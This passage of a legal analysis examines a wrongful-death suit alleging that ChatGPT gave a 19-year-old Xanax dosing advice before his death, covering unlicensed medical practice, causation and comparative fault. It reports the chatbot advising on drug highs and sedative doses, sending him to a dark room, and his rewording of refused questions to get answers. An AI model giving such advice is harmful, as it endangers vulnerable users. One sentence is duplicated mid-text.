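OpenAI will reply that ChatGPT refused Nelson several times and he kept asking. In December 2024, he demanded to know how much Xanax and alcohol together would kill a man, so he evidently knew the combination could be fatal. If he read the caution about alcohol on May 31, he disregarded it, and a jury may doubt that a stronger warning would have stopped him. He had been drinking that night, which probably impaired his judgment and made any written warning less likely to work.

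The warning claims are probably weaker than the design claims, because a warning works only if the user acts on it, while a design that withheld the dose would not have depended on Nelson's judgment. The parents can narrow the gap by arguing that ChatGPT should have done more than caution him, such as asking whether he had been drinking before it mentioned an amount. He would then have had to answer truthfully or lie, and a truthful answer should have ended any discussion of Xanax.

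## The claim that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence

The parents' fifth claim, negligence based on the unauthorised practice of medicine, does not depend on ChatGPT being a product. It could still go forward if the San Francisco judge follows Kuhl and dismisses the four design and warning claims. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would not help against the fifth claim, which treats ChatGPT's advice to Nelson as a service that only licensed people may provide.

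Press reports differ on which law the claim relies on. Bloomberg Law quotes the complaint's allegation that ChatGPT "engaged in the unlicensed practice of medicine" by recommending doses, but describes the claim as one under a newer law on AI that appears to hold a medical licence. The Daily Journal reports that the parents allege violations of both that law and the ban on practising medicine without a licence. They probably plead the two together, as Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) does for a pastor who nearly died of blood clots after following ChatGPT's advice to rest. Two of the parents' three legal teams wrote that complaint, so it is a fair guide to their argument.

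### What California counts as practising medicine

The older law, California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052*, makes it a crime to treat "the sick or afflicted" without a state certificate, or to advertise doing so. It also covers anyone without a certificate who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for" any physical or mental condition. A person can break this law without claiming to be a doctor. The penalty can include a fine of up to $10,000 and imprisonment.

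Two definitions in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 2030-2041* (2010) help the parents. A "person" can be a corporation or a limited liability company, which covers every OpenAI defendant. A diagnosis is any attempt, paid or free, to find out whether someone has a physical or mental disorder, and it expressly includes using a machine to make a diagnosis and telling that person the result.

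The law exempts emergency help and family remedies. Since 2003 it has also exempted herbalists and other alternative practitioners who tell their clients in writing that they are not licensed doctors, but not if they prescribe controlled drugs, and Xanax is one. (The Winters complaint gets this exemption backwards. It says OpenAI "did not" do two of the things that would forfeit it, which is the opposite of what Winters needs.)

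The closest California case is *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007). A 19-year-old Stanford student ordered an antidepressant from a website and filled in a questionnaire. Christian Hageseth, a psychiatrist in Colorado with no California licence, approved the order. The student later killed himself, with alcohol and the drug in his blood. A California appeals court let the state prosecute Hageseth under section 2052, even though he had acted entirely from Colorado. Someone can therefore practise medicine on a Californian over the internet, based on what the patient types. But Hageseth was a human being who approved a specific patient's order, and nobody at OpenAI did anything like that for Nelson.

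### From a licensing offence to a negligence claim

Prosecutors enforce section 2052, and it gives patients no right to sue. The parents therefore rely on negligence per se, which uses the breach of a safety statute to presume that the defendant was careless. Under the California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669*, the presumption arises if four conditions hold:

1. The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
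2. The violation caused the death or injury.
3. The death or injury resulted from the kind of event the law was designed to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the class of people the law was designed to protect.

The judge decides the last two, because they depend on what the legislature meant, and a jury normally decides the others. The last two should also be easier for the parents to establish. California licenses doctors to protect the public from incompetent treatment, and a death after bad advice about a sedative is close to the main kind of harm that licensing is meant to prevent.

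The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, treats negligence per se as a presumption of negligence, and appeals courts have held that it requires an ordinary negligence claim. That may help the parents, because if the judge decides that OpenAI did not practise medicine, they can argue that the same count still alleges negligence in advising Nelson, or ask to amend it to do so.

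A defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a reasonably careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se* puts the burden of proving such an excuse on the party that broke the law. OpenAI's best evidence would be the Model Spec's limit on regulated advice. The parents would reply that OpenAI knew its models did not yet fully follow that document but kept offering them to the public.

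### Section 4999.9 and the date it took effect

The newer law, section 4999.9 of the same code, comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 11, 2025. California already barred unlicensed people from using titles such as "M.D.", and the bill makes those rules enforceable against a company whose AI uses such terms in its advertising or functionality. It also forbids any wording that implies the advice comes from "a natural person in possession of the appropriate license". Each use is a separate violation. A California Assembly committee analysis records no opposition to the bill and a 17-0 vote in an earlier committee.

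The professional licensing boards enforce section 4999.9 and can ask a court for an injunction. Nothing in the text lets a private person sue, and in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010) the California Supreme Court refused to infer such a right unless the legislature clearly intended one. That doesn't by itself defeat the claim because, as Winters's lawyers point out, negligence per se can borrow the standard of care from a statute that creates no right to sue, as it does with traffic laws. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that New York legislators were advancing a bill that would let users sue over chatbots posing as licensed professionals.

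The statute's wording is a bigger problem for the parents. According to PPC Land, they argue that ChatGPT did what the statute was meant to prevent when it recommended doses, diagnosed Nelson's tolerance and predicted drug effects from his weight. But none of that implies that a licensed human was answering. Nelson trusted ChatGPT because of its access to the whole internet, which is a reason to trust a machine.

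Pennsylvania has a much better case of this type than the Nelsons. The state took action against Character.AI's owner on May 1, 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026). Cooley (2026), a law firm, describes allegations that a character called Emilie said it was a doctor with seven years' experience in psychiatry and gave an invented Pennsylvania licence number. Cooley thinks such claims may be enough to break Pennsylvania's law even if the chatbot never treated anyone. No report of the Nelson chats mentions anything similar.

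The parents could cite the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*, which reads section 4999.9 more broadly, as banning "clinical terminology" that could lead a consumer to think an AI system is acting as a licensed provider. The clinical style of GPT-4o's last answer might fit that description. But a licensing board cannot widen a statute, and the test in section 4999.9 is whether the words imply a human licence-holder.

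A further obstacle is that Section 4999.9 took effect on January 1, 2026, seven months after Nelson died. California courts presume that a new statute applies only to later events unless the legislature clearly meant otherwise, and the bill contains nothing about past conduct.

The Supreme Court of California dealt with almost the same problem in *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004). For decades, state law had stopped injured workers from using workplace-safety rules to prove negligence against anyone but their own employer. The legislature then changed the law, and Rowdy Elsner, a roofer, wanted to use the rules against a general contractor over an accident that came before the change. The court held that he could not, because applying the new law would have changed the legal consequences of past conduct by holding the contractor to standards that a jury could not previously have used against him.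 The parents would be asking for the same thing if they used section 4999.9 to judge what OpenAI did in May 2025. Winters's lawyers give the January date in their complaint but do not explain how the statute could apply to an injury the previous July.

The parents also cite section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which took effect the same day. (PPC Land wrongly gives the number as 1741.46.) It bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm "autonomously". If that was never a valid defence, the parents don't need the new provision. If it was valid in 2025, removing it now would increase OpenAI's liability for past conduct, which *Elsner* forbids.

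Section 4999.9 can still support an injunction covering what OpenAI does now, because an injunction governs future conduct and a judge applies the law in force at the time of the ruling. The parents would most naturally invoke the section through their unfair-competition claim, which can be based on violations of other statutes. They would have to show that today's ChatGPT, or ChatGPT Health, implies that a licensed human is giving the advice. OpenAI's statement that the service is meant to support medical care rather than replace it weighs against that.

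OpenAI can also use the new law to argue that section 2052 does not cover AI advice. In 2025 the legislature wrote a chapter titled "Health Advice From Artificial Intelligence" and prohibited only posing as a licensed professional, which would have been strange if unlicensed AI advice was already a crime under section 2052. The parents can reply that the bill leaves section 2052 unchanged, and that lawmakers often add a specific offence to a general one. That is a respectable answer, but a judge who is uneasy about calling software a doctor may prefer OpenAI's reading.

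t is a respectable answer, but a judge who is uneasy about calling software a doctor may prefer OpenAI's reading.

### Personal advice, a dose and a symptom

The claim for damages therefore depends on section 2052. The parents argue that ChatGPT's advice was personal, that it covered doses and symptoms, and that a human who gave the same advice would need a licence. These points sound reasonable, but other sources of health advice share some of these features, and people don't generally think of them as practising medicine.

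| Source of advice | Personal? | Doses or symptoms? | Would a human need a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's leaflet | No, every patient gets the same text | Both, in general terms | Not to write it |
| Poison-control website | Yes, if it asks for age, weight and amount | Assesses a dose already taken | Probably; nurses and pharmacists usually answer the telephone version |
| Friend with medical knowledge | Yes | Often both | On a literal reading, unless an exemption applies |
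| Symptom checker | Yes, within fixed questions | Symptoms, but seldom doses | Probably, to name a likely illness |
| ChatGPT on May 31 | Yes | Both | Probably |

The leaflet is the easiest to distinguish because section 2052 concerns treating a particular person's condition, while a leaflet goes to everyone who collects the drug, after a doctor has prescribed it.

Poison-control websites are harder for the parents to distinguish from ChatGPT. Some ask what someone swallowed, how much, when, and how the person feels, and then say whether to stay at home or go to hospital. This fits a literal reading of the definition of diagnosis, because the site determines whether someone is ill and reports the result. Symptom checkers fit the definition even better. Such tools have been online for many years, and California does not seem to have prosecuted anyone for running one. A judge will want a reading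 of section 2052 that does not prohibit them, so the parents cannot rely only on ChatGPT's personal answers about symptoms.

The plaintiffs can point out that ChatGPT recommended a treatment. A poison-control site assesses a drug that someone has already taken, while ChatGPT suggested that Nelson take another drug and gave an amount. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, a law firm's analysis of the Winters suit, similarly distinguishes informational support from clinical decision-making. OpenAI may say that "prescribe" means writing an order for a pharmacy to fill. But section 2052 covers anyone who "prescribes for any ailment", which more naturally means recommending a remedy.

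Comparing ChatGPT with a friend shows how broadly that reading could apply. A nursing student who told her nauseous roommate to take half a Xanax would be doing what ChatGPT did, and the exemption for family remedies was hardly written for controlled sedatives. A prosecutor would be unlikely to charge her, but a volunteer at a drug-checking tent who advised someone to start with a quarter of a pill would have more reason to worry about being charged. It would help the parents to stress that OpenAI gives advice as a business, to people who cannot judge its competence, although section 2052 applies whether or not anyone pays.

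The claim also fits some of Nelson's conversations much better than others. Advice on how to get stronger hallucinations from cough syrup was reckless, but it did not treat any ailment. The parents' best example is the last conversation, because it concerned nausea, which is an ailment. Their next best is probably the May 2, 2025 plan for tapering off kratom with another drug to ease withdrawal, which is what an addiction clinic provides. On May 17, ChatGPT told Nelson that the blurred vision he had asked about was normal, which looks like a reassuring diagnosis. The stored note that he had a "severe" substance use disorder might be another diagnosis, if the system reached that conclusion itself and wasn't repeating something he had typed.

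### Whether OpenAI can practise through software

To establish a violation of section 2052, the parents must show that OpenAI was practising medicine when ChatGPT answered Nelson, because the software is not a legal person and cannot violate the section itself.

*In re Reynoso* (2007) is good support for the family's claim. A company ran a website where customers typed in their details and software prepared their bankruptcy papers, deciding where the information belonged and which legal exemptions to claim. The federal appeals court that covers California described the service as "personalized—albeit automated—counsel". Applying California law, it held that the company had practised law without a licence, even though the advice came from a program.

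OpenAI can distinguish the case in two ways. The bankruptcy company had advertised its software as an expert system that knew the law, while OpenAI told users not to treat ChatGPT's answers as professional advice. The bankruptcy software also followed rules its makers had chosen, whereas nobody at OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should suggest Xanax for nausea. This second distinction is less persuasive than it sounds, because OpenAI trained the model, ran it on its own computers and offered it to the public knowing that people asked it about their health. A clinic that hired an unqualified assistant would likewise be subject to the licensing law even if it never listened to what he told patients.

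The scale of ChatGPT's use is a better argument for OpenAI. According to PPC Land, the parents cite OpenAI's own figure that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health. If every tailored answer counted as practising medicine, OpenAI would be committing crimes on an enormous scale, and could not solve this by getting a licence, because California licenses only natural persons. Many of those answers help people. A judge would be reluctant to read a criminal statute that way, and the parents' lawyers would be wise not to ask for it. They need only a ruling that a company practises medicine when its software recommends an amount of a controlled drug for a symptom the user reported.

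Even that ruling would raise a free-speech question. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Texas had violated the First Amendment by punishing a retired veterinarian for advising pet owners by email without examining the animals. The decision does not bind California courts, and a judge could find stronger reasons to regulate advice about human sedatives. But it suggests that a licensing law is harder to defend when the unlicensed "treatment" consists entirely of words.

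### Whether the missing licence caused the death

The second condition of negligence per se is that the violation itself caused the harm, which has long been hard to show for licensing laws. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a New York chiropractor with no medical licence treated a woman who then became paralysed. New York's highest court held that the jury could not infer negligence from the missing licence. It reasoned that the lack of a licence could have harmed her only if he had treated her less skilfully than a doctor would have, and she could prove that directly. New York later changed the rule for medicine by statute. California has no equivalent statute, so OpenAI is likely to make the argument that succeeded in *Brown*.

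Bergman, one of the parents' lawyers, said in the Tech Justice Law press release that a licensed doctor who behaved this way would face severe legal consequences. That is surely right, but it means the advice was bad whoever gave it, which is close to an argument OpenAI could make against this claim.

The parents have a good answer, though. The chiropractor could have obeyed the law by qualifying as a doctor and then given the same treatment. OpenAI could not have obtained a licence, so it could have obeyed only by withholding the advice, and ChatGPT would then not have advised Nelson on a Xanax dose. OpenAI would still argue that the statute is meant to prevent incompetent treatment, so the parents must prove incompetence. They probably can, since ChatGPT treated kratom as compatible with a sedative, which a toxicologist would not have done.

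The licensing law would help the parents mainly because courts generally hold someone who practises medicine without a licence to the standard of a competent doctor. Even if the parents still have to prove that the advice was bad, they could compare it with what a doctor would have told a young man who had taken too much kratom and felt sick. In the other negligence claims, the jury would ask what a reasonable software company would have done, and OpenAI could point to competitors whose chatbots made similar mistakes.

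### Nippon Life's suit over legal advice

The insurer Nippon Life has brought a similar claim against OpenAI over legal advice. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen it, and she turned to ChatGPT. According to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the insurer says she then filed 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, followed by a new lawsuit. In March 2026, Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago for interfering with the settlement, abuse of process and practising law without a licence (Nippon Life, 2026). It is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

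In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss Nippon Life's case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, and that responsibility lies with the people who misuse the chatbot, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The case was still pending on October 9, when Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, found a weakness in the insurer's pleading. Illinois has one statute that bars unlicensed individuals from practising law and another, from 1917, that bars corporations from providing legal services. Nippon Life relied on the first, although the second fits OpenAI better. Nelson's parents don't face that choice, because section 2052 covers both individuals and companies.

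Nelson's parents also have a more sympathetic position than Nippon Life. Licensing laws for lawyers mainly protect clients, and Nippon Life was the opponent of the person ChatGPT advised. Nelson was the user, so he belongs to the class that a medical licensing law protects. However, Nippon Life can point to motions that ChatGPT drafted, which is work that people pay lawyers to do, while the parents can point only to a conversation.

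OpenAI can easily extend its argument about users to medicine. Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself in court, and the company can say that she used ChatGPT as a tool for doing so. People may also treat their own nausea without a licence, and OpenAI can say that Nelson did that. But *Designed to Cross*, a Stanford Law School commentary on the Nippon Life case, argues that the line between legal information and legal practice depends on what a company builds its system to do, not on the system's accuracy or disclaimers. On that view, the parents' strongest evidence would be any training records that show how OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to answer someone who described a symptom and asked about a drug.

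## Causation and Nelson's own conduct

Whichever claims survive a demurrer, Nelson's parents can recover damages only if they connect OpenAI's wrongdoing to their son's death. According to CBS News, they allege that he would still be alive if not for ChatGPT's flawed programming. A toxicologist can say what killed Nelson, but the jury would have to determine mostly from the chat logs why he took Xanax on a night when he had also drunk alcohol and taken too much kratom.

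### The substantial-factor test

In California, plaintiffs must prove that the defendant's wrongful conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), asks whether a reasonable person would say that the conduct helped to cause the harm. A remote or trivial contribution is not enough, but the conduct doesn't have to be the only cause. Judges usually add the "but for" test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

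"Conduct" here means the specific act or omission that puts the defendant at fault, so jurors would not have to imagine a world without ChatGPT. On the design claims, they would ask what would have happened if ChatGPT had checked for alcohol or withheld the dose. On the licensing claim, they would ask what would have happened if it had offered no treatment for nausea. On the warning claims, they would ask what would have happened if it had given the same answer with a clearer warning. Of these comparisons, the last favours OpenAI most.

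If the evidence shows only an even chance of causation, the judge must rule for OpenAI without asking the jury. Otherwise judges usually leave causation to jurors, though OpenAI may seek an early ruling by citing *Modisette v. Apple* (2018). In that case, a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, crashed into a family's car and killed their young daughter. The family argued that Apple should have made the app lock while someone was driving. A California appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit, partly because the phone's design was too remote a cause of the crash. But unlike FaceTime, which had not suggested making a call at the wheel, ChatGPT suggested taking Xanax.

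### What killed him

The toxicology report attributes the death to a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom. Xanax therefore contributed, but the report doesn't establish that Nelson would have lived without it. OpenAI could call an expert to testify that the alcohol and kratom would have stopped his breathing even without the Xanax. General Motors had comparable evidence in *Soule*, where it argued that the collision would have broken the driver's ankles whatever the car's design. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have given the jury a specific instruction on that point.

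The public facts slightly favor the parents on causation. A blood alcohol level of 0.125 percent makes most people drunk but is far below the levels that usually kill, and most people who die with kratom in their blood have also taken other drugs. But Nelson asked that night about 7-OH, the stronger relative of kratom. If he also took some, the Xanax may have mattered less.

Under the but-for test, the Xanax was clearly a cause if the death required all three drugs, and clearly not a cause if alcohol and kratom were enough and the Xanax added nothing important. The test works badly if alcohol and kratom would have killed him but Xanax and kratom would have done so too, because, applied literally, it would count neither the alcohol nor the Xanax as a cause. California courts avoid that result by leaving the but-for sentence out of the jury instruction. In the tobacco case *Major v. R.J. Reynolds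 Tobacco Co.* (2017), an appeals court approved doing so where several partial combinations of causes could each have produced the harm.

OpenAI can dispute causation whether Nelson took the amount of Xanax ChatGPT suggested or more. ChatGPT gave a range that is roughly what a doctor would prescribe to someone starting the drug for anxiety. If Nelson stayed within it, OpenAI can argue that so small a dose made little difference, and if he took more, it can argue that he went beyond the advice. A toxicologist could rebut the small-dose argument by explaining that sedatives a person would tolerate separately can be fatal together. To explain a larger dose, the parents would need the earlier conversations, including one on May 13 in which, according to PPC Land, ChatGPT described the timeline of a Xanax high for someone of Nelson's weight and tolerance.

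### What led him to take the Xanax

Nelson's parents explain his conduct first by his reliance on ChatGPT. By May 2025 he had been asking it about drugs for a year and a half, and he believed it had to be right. However, he was already looking for a strong kratom high in November 2023, when ChatGPT was still refusing to help. If it had kept refusing, he might have gone on using drugs anyway, and perhaps as many.

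Eric Goldman, the law professor who favours OpenAI on free speech, has a similar doubt about most of the chatbot suits, which allege complex psychological effects. "Trying to reverse-engineer a single cause is just not possible in most cases," he told the Times in the report carried by The Star. He is probably right that nobody can isolate why Nelson used drugs or came to depend on a chatbot, but the parents don't need a single cause. Under *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), the instruction for negligence cases with multiple causes, a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm can't avoid responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor. The parents have to explain only one decision on one night, not his addiction, and his months of reliance on the chatbot matter mainly as a reason he would have trusted its answer.

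OpenAI's best evidence about that decision is that Nelson brought up Xanax himself. He evidently had access to some, and he seems to have mixed it with kratom two weeks earlier without lasting harm. A jury could conclude that he would have taken it whatever ChatGPT told him. The model's phrase in the Times account, "if you're gonna do it anyway", implies the same, but a chatbot's words are poor evidence of what its user intended.

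The parents can reply that Nelson appears to have asked before he acted. He wanted to know whether Xanax would help, and ChatGPT's answer gave him a reason to take it and an amount. They can also argue that OpenAI should not be able to treat May 17 as an independent cause, because ChatGPT had told him that day that Xanax could relieve kratom nausea. If he learned of the remedy from ChatGPT, the fact that he raised it on May 31 helps OpenAI much less.

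The causation argument depends on when Nelson took the pill, which is not clear from the press accounts. If he swallowed it before 12:21 a.m. and then asked whether it would work, ChatGPT's final answer cannot have caused him to take it, and his parents would have to rely on its earlier advice and its failure to tell him to get help.

That failure is the last part of the parents' case on causation. Moneywise's *A Texas family is suing OpenAI* quotes the complaint's allegation that ChatGPT "failed to recognize the physical indicators that Sam was dying", which were blurred vision and hiccups. The parents will need a doctor to support this, because blurred vision is also an ordinary side effect of Xanax and hiccups are not a standard sign of failing breathing. If he did report those symptoms that night, they may mean that the Xanax was already working. Their lawyers also say in the Tech Justice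 Law press release that ChatGPT encouraged him to go to a dark, quiet room. That is bad advice for someone who may stop breathing, because he needs another person to notice.

Whether Nelson would have sought help is uncertain. ChatGPT had urged him to do so on May 17, and the conversation went on for another ten hours. But he had gone to a clinic with his mother the day before he died, and he was at the family home, so waking someone would have taken little effort. OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. The parents would answer that the pastors had not recommended what killed the young man. A defendant who helps create a danger usually has to do more about it than a bystander does.

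### Suicides, crimes and intervening causes

A defendant whose carelessness contributed to a death can be relieved of liability if a later event, called an intervening cause, was extraordinary enough to count as a superseding cause. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant who blames a third party's later misconduct must prove that the misconduct came after its own conduct, that it was a highly unusual response to the situation, that the defendant had no reason to expect it, and that it led to a different kind of harm from the one the defendant could have expected.

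OpenAI would struggle to prove that a third party's extraordinary misconduct relieves it of responsibility for Nelson's death. The obvious third party is whoever supplied the Xanax, but a company whose chatbot answers questions about recreational Xanax can hardly call the supply extraordinary. Nelson's own decisions to drink and to take the pill are not a third party's misconduct, though they bear on whether ChatGPT's answer caused his death and how much of the blame is his. It is also foreseeable, in the ordinary sense, that a 19-year-old who asks about drugs after midnight has been drinking.

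Causation is harder to prove in suicide cases because California courts, since *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), have generally treated suicide as ending a careless defendant's responsibility, unless the carelessness produced an impulse that the person could not control. Adam Raine's parents may therefore have to show that months of conversation changed what he wanted, or find a way around the rule. Nelson's parents do not have this burden, because nothing reported from their son's last conversation suggests that he meant to die. He wanted to stop feeling sick, and the danger came from the remedy ChatGPT suggested.

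When the harm results from a crime, another person's intentional act comes between the chatbot and the victim. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant is not liable if it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation it created to commit that type of act. OpenAI's argument in the Florida State University case, that it could not have known what the gunman planned, resembles this defence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal post about such cases and the suicides, predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

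The causal chain in Nelson's case may be shorter than in either type, running from a message to a pill to his death in a single night. That holds only if his parents focus on that night. If they argue that ChatGPT made him an addict, they will have to address the psychological questions that complicate the suicide cases and the evidence that he wanted drugs before ChatGPT would discuss them.

### What OpenAI argued in the Raine case

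OpenAI will probably argue causation here as it did in its November 2025 answer in the Adam Raine case. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company wrote that a full reading of Raine's chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It cited his own statement that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

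OpenAI also blamed Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to the filing quoted by Futurism. TechSpot reports that the company pointed to its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, and to a clause about not relying on ChatGPT's output. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Bloomberg, via Claims Journal, 2025).

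The argument about earlier problems applies well to Nelson, who was interested in drugs before ChatGPT gave him any advice about them. His case fits the argument about referrals less well. ChatGPT refused him at first and treated the reported overdose on May 17 as an emergency, but according to Gizmodo's report on the complaint, on the last night it never told him to get urgent medical attention.

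Misuse is a weaker defence than the list in the Raine filing suggests. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* requires the defendant to prove misuse once the plaintiff produces evidence that the use was intended or reasonably foreseeable. Under the Council's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024), misuse is a complete defence to strict liability only if it was both unforeseeable and the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI's rules against such uses suggest that it foresaw them, and its system had saved a note about Nelson's drug problem a year before he died. His misuse is therefore much more likely to reduce the damages than to defeat the claim.

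### Comparative fault

California's basic negligence statute makes people responsible for harm they carelessly cause, except to the extent that the injured person brought it on themselves. Courts once read that exception as barring injured people from recovering anything if they had been even slightly careless. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), the California Supreme Court replaced the bar with comparative fault, under which the jury assigns each side a percentage of the blame and the judge reduces the damages by the victim's share. Three years later, in *Daly v. General Motors*, the court extended the rule to strict product liability. A plaintiff in California who is 80 percent to blame can still recover 20 percent of the loss, whereas many other states would award nothing.

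Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), OpenAI must prove that Nelson was careless and that his carelessness was a substantial factor in his death. A separate instruction applies the same rule when the careless person has died and relatives are suing. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* also allows jurors to assign part of the blame to people nobody has sued, provided that the percentages total 100.

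The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a jury values the parents' losses at $5 million, with $1 million for financial losses and $4 million for the loss of their son's love and companionship. It assigns 50 percent of the blame to OpenAI, 40 percent to Nelson and 10 percent to an unknown person who sold him the Xanax.

| Type of loss | Full amount | What comes off | OpenAI pays |
|---|---|---|---|
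| Financial | $1,000,000 | Nelson's 40 percent | $600,000 |
| Love and companionship | $4,000,000 | Nelson's 40 percent and the seller's 10 percent | $2,000,000 |
| Total | $5,000,000 | | $2,600,000 |

OpenAI pays the seller's share of the financial loss as well as its own, but only its own share of the other losses. If the jury had left the seller out and divided the blame 60 to 40, OpenAI would have paid $3 million. It therefore has good reason to blame people who are not parties to the suit.

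Jurors could easily assign Nelson a large share of the fault. He drank although ChatGPT had warned him about mixing alcohol with Xanax, he had learned to reword questions that it refused, and he knew that the combination could kill. Being drunk would not excuse him. Under the jury instruction reproduced in Forms Workflow's *California Jury Instructions*, using alcohol or drugs isn't necessarily negligent, but people who use them must act as carefully as people who don't. Jurors may still blame him less than a sober adult reading the logs would expect, because of his age, his recorded addiction, and his asking for advice instead of simply taking the pill.

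The parents have an unusual argument for leaving some of this evidence out of the calculation of fault. In *Harb v. City of Bakersfield* (2015), a doctor had a stroke while driving, and responders thought he was drunk. The defendants blamed him for not controlling his blood pressure. An appeals court held that jurors should not count a patient's carelessness before treatment against him. Ikuta (2025), writing in *Advocate*, a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers, calls the decision invaluable in malpractice cases. If ChatGPT was acting as a medical adviser, as the parents say, the kratom Nelson took before asking about his nausea should not count against him, because it created the condition he wanted help with.

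That argument would probably not cover the alcohol, since Nelson was not asking ChatGPT to treat the effects of drinking, and it would certainly not cover anything he did after ChatGPT answered. It also fits the licensing claim much better than the product claims. A judge may not be willing to treat a chatbot as a doctor when dividing blame, since it does not see patients by appointment.

Illegal drug use does not automatically defeat the suit either. In *Chavez v. Glock* (2012), a police officer sued the maker of his pistol over its design after his three-year-old son found the gun and shot him. The appeals court held that even if the way he stored the gun was a crime, a jury should decide his share of the responsibility. California bars negligence claims by people whose own felony caused their injury, but only if they were convicted of it, and Nelson had no such conviction. If he had no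 prescription for the Xanax, OpenAI could use negligence per se against him, much as his parents use it against OpenAI. That would make it easier to prove that he was careless but would not determine his share of the responsibility.

### Section 1714.46 and the autonomy defence

The parents also invoke California Civil Code section 1714.46, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It came from Assembly Bill 316, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. Here it would rule out the argument that GPT-4o wrote the sentence about Xanax on its own and that the model, rather than OpenAI, is therefore to blame.

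According to a California Legislature analysis, the concern behind the bill was that an AI's outputs may seem detached from any human's control, and no statute had addressed whether that was a defence. The analysis also notes that a negligence plaintiff must still prove both that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury in fact and that the connection was close enough for legal responsibility.

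The section expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Senate amendments of September 2 clarified the bill's effect on such defences (California Legislature, 2025). OpenAI can therefore still argue that Nelson would have taken the Xanax anyway, that alcohol and kratom killed him, or that he was mostly at fault.

The largest gap in the law concerns foreseeability. OpenAI could not argue that the model acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have predicted the model's answer, which is nearly the same argument. A judge would have to decide when evidence that the model is unpredictable becomes the forbidden defence. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But it will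 probably change little in this case, even if the court applies it to a death that came seven months before it took effect. OpenAI's causation defence in Raine concerned what the user did, and the section still allows that defence.

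## Wrongful death, the survival action and damages

Nelson's parents bring two claims because California law treats the harm to his family and the harm to Nelson as separate injuries. The wrongful-death action, under section 377.60 of the Code of Civil Procedure, seeks damages for the family's losses. The survival action continues the claim Nelson had when he died, which section 377.30 passes to his successor.

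Under the old English rule, an injured person's claim ended when they died, and relatives had no claim of their own. Legislatures addressed these two problems with separate statutes, and the two kinds of claim still follow different rules.

| | Wrongful-death action | Survival action |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | Relatives listed in the statute, or the estate's representative on their behalf | The estate's representative or, if there is none, Nelson's successor in interest |
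| Losses | Funeral costs, the financial help he would have given, and his love and companionship | His own financial losses before he died |
| Punitive damages | No, unless a criminal court has convicted the defendant of felony homicide | Yes, on proof of malice, oppression or fraud |

### What the family can recover

Most of any wrongful-death award would be for the loss of Nelson's love, companionship and moral support. The family can also claim for the financial help he would probably have given them. However, as a 19-year-old student he was presumably costing them money, and jurors cannot simply award what he would have earned over a career.

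In *Krouse v. Graham* (1977), the California Supreme Court held that relatives suing for wrongful death can recover for losing someone's company but not for their grief, so jurors have to value the loss of Nelson's company separately from his family's sorrow. The claim also doesn't cover Turner-Scott's shock at finding her son. California lets close relatives sue separately for that kind of distress, but generally only if they were present when the injury happened and knew it was happening.

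OpenAI can try to reduce the award by questioning how close the family was. PPC Land reports that Nelson's mother described him as close to the family, while the logs show how much he told ChatGPT about his drug use. Pressing that point against a bereaved mother would be risky before a jury.

No cap applies to damages for these non-financial losses. California caps them in malpractice suits against licensed health care providers, but OpenAI has no such licence, so it could not use the cap even if a judge held that ChatGPT had practised medicine.

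### Whether Angus Scott can sue

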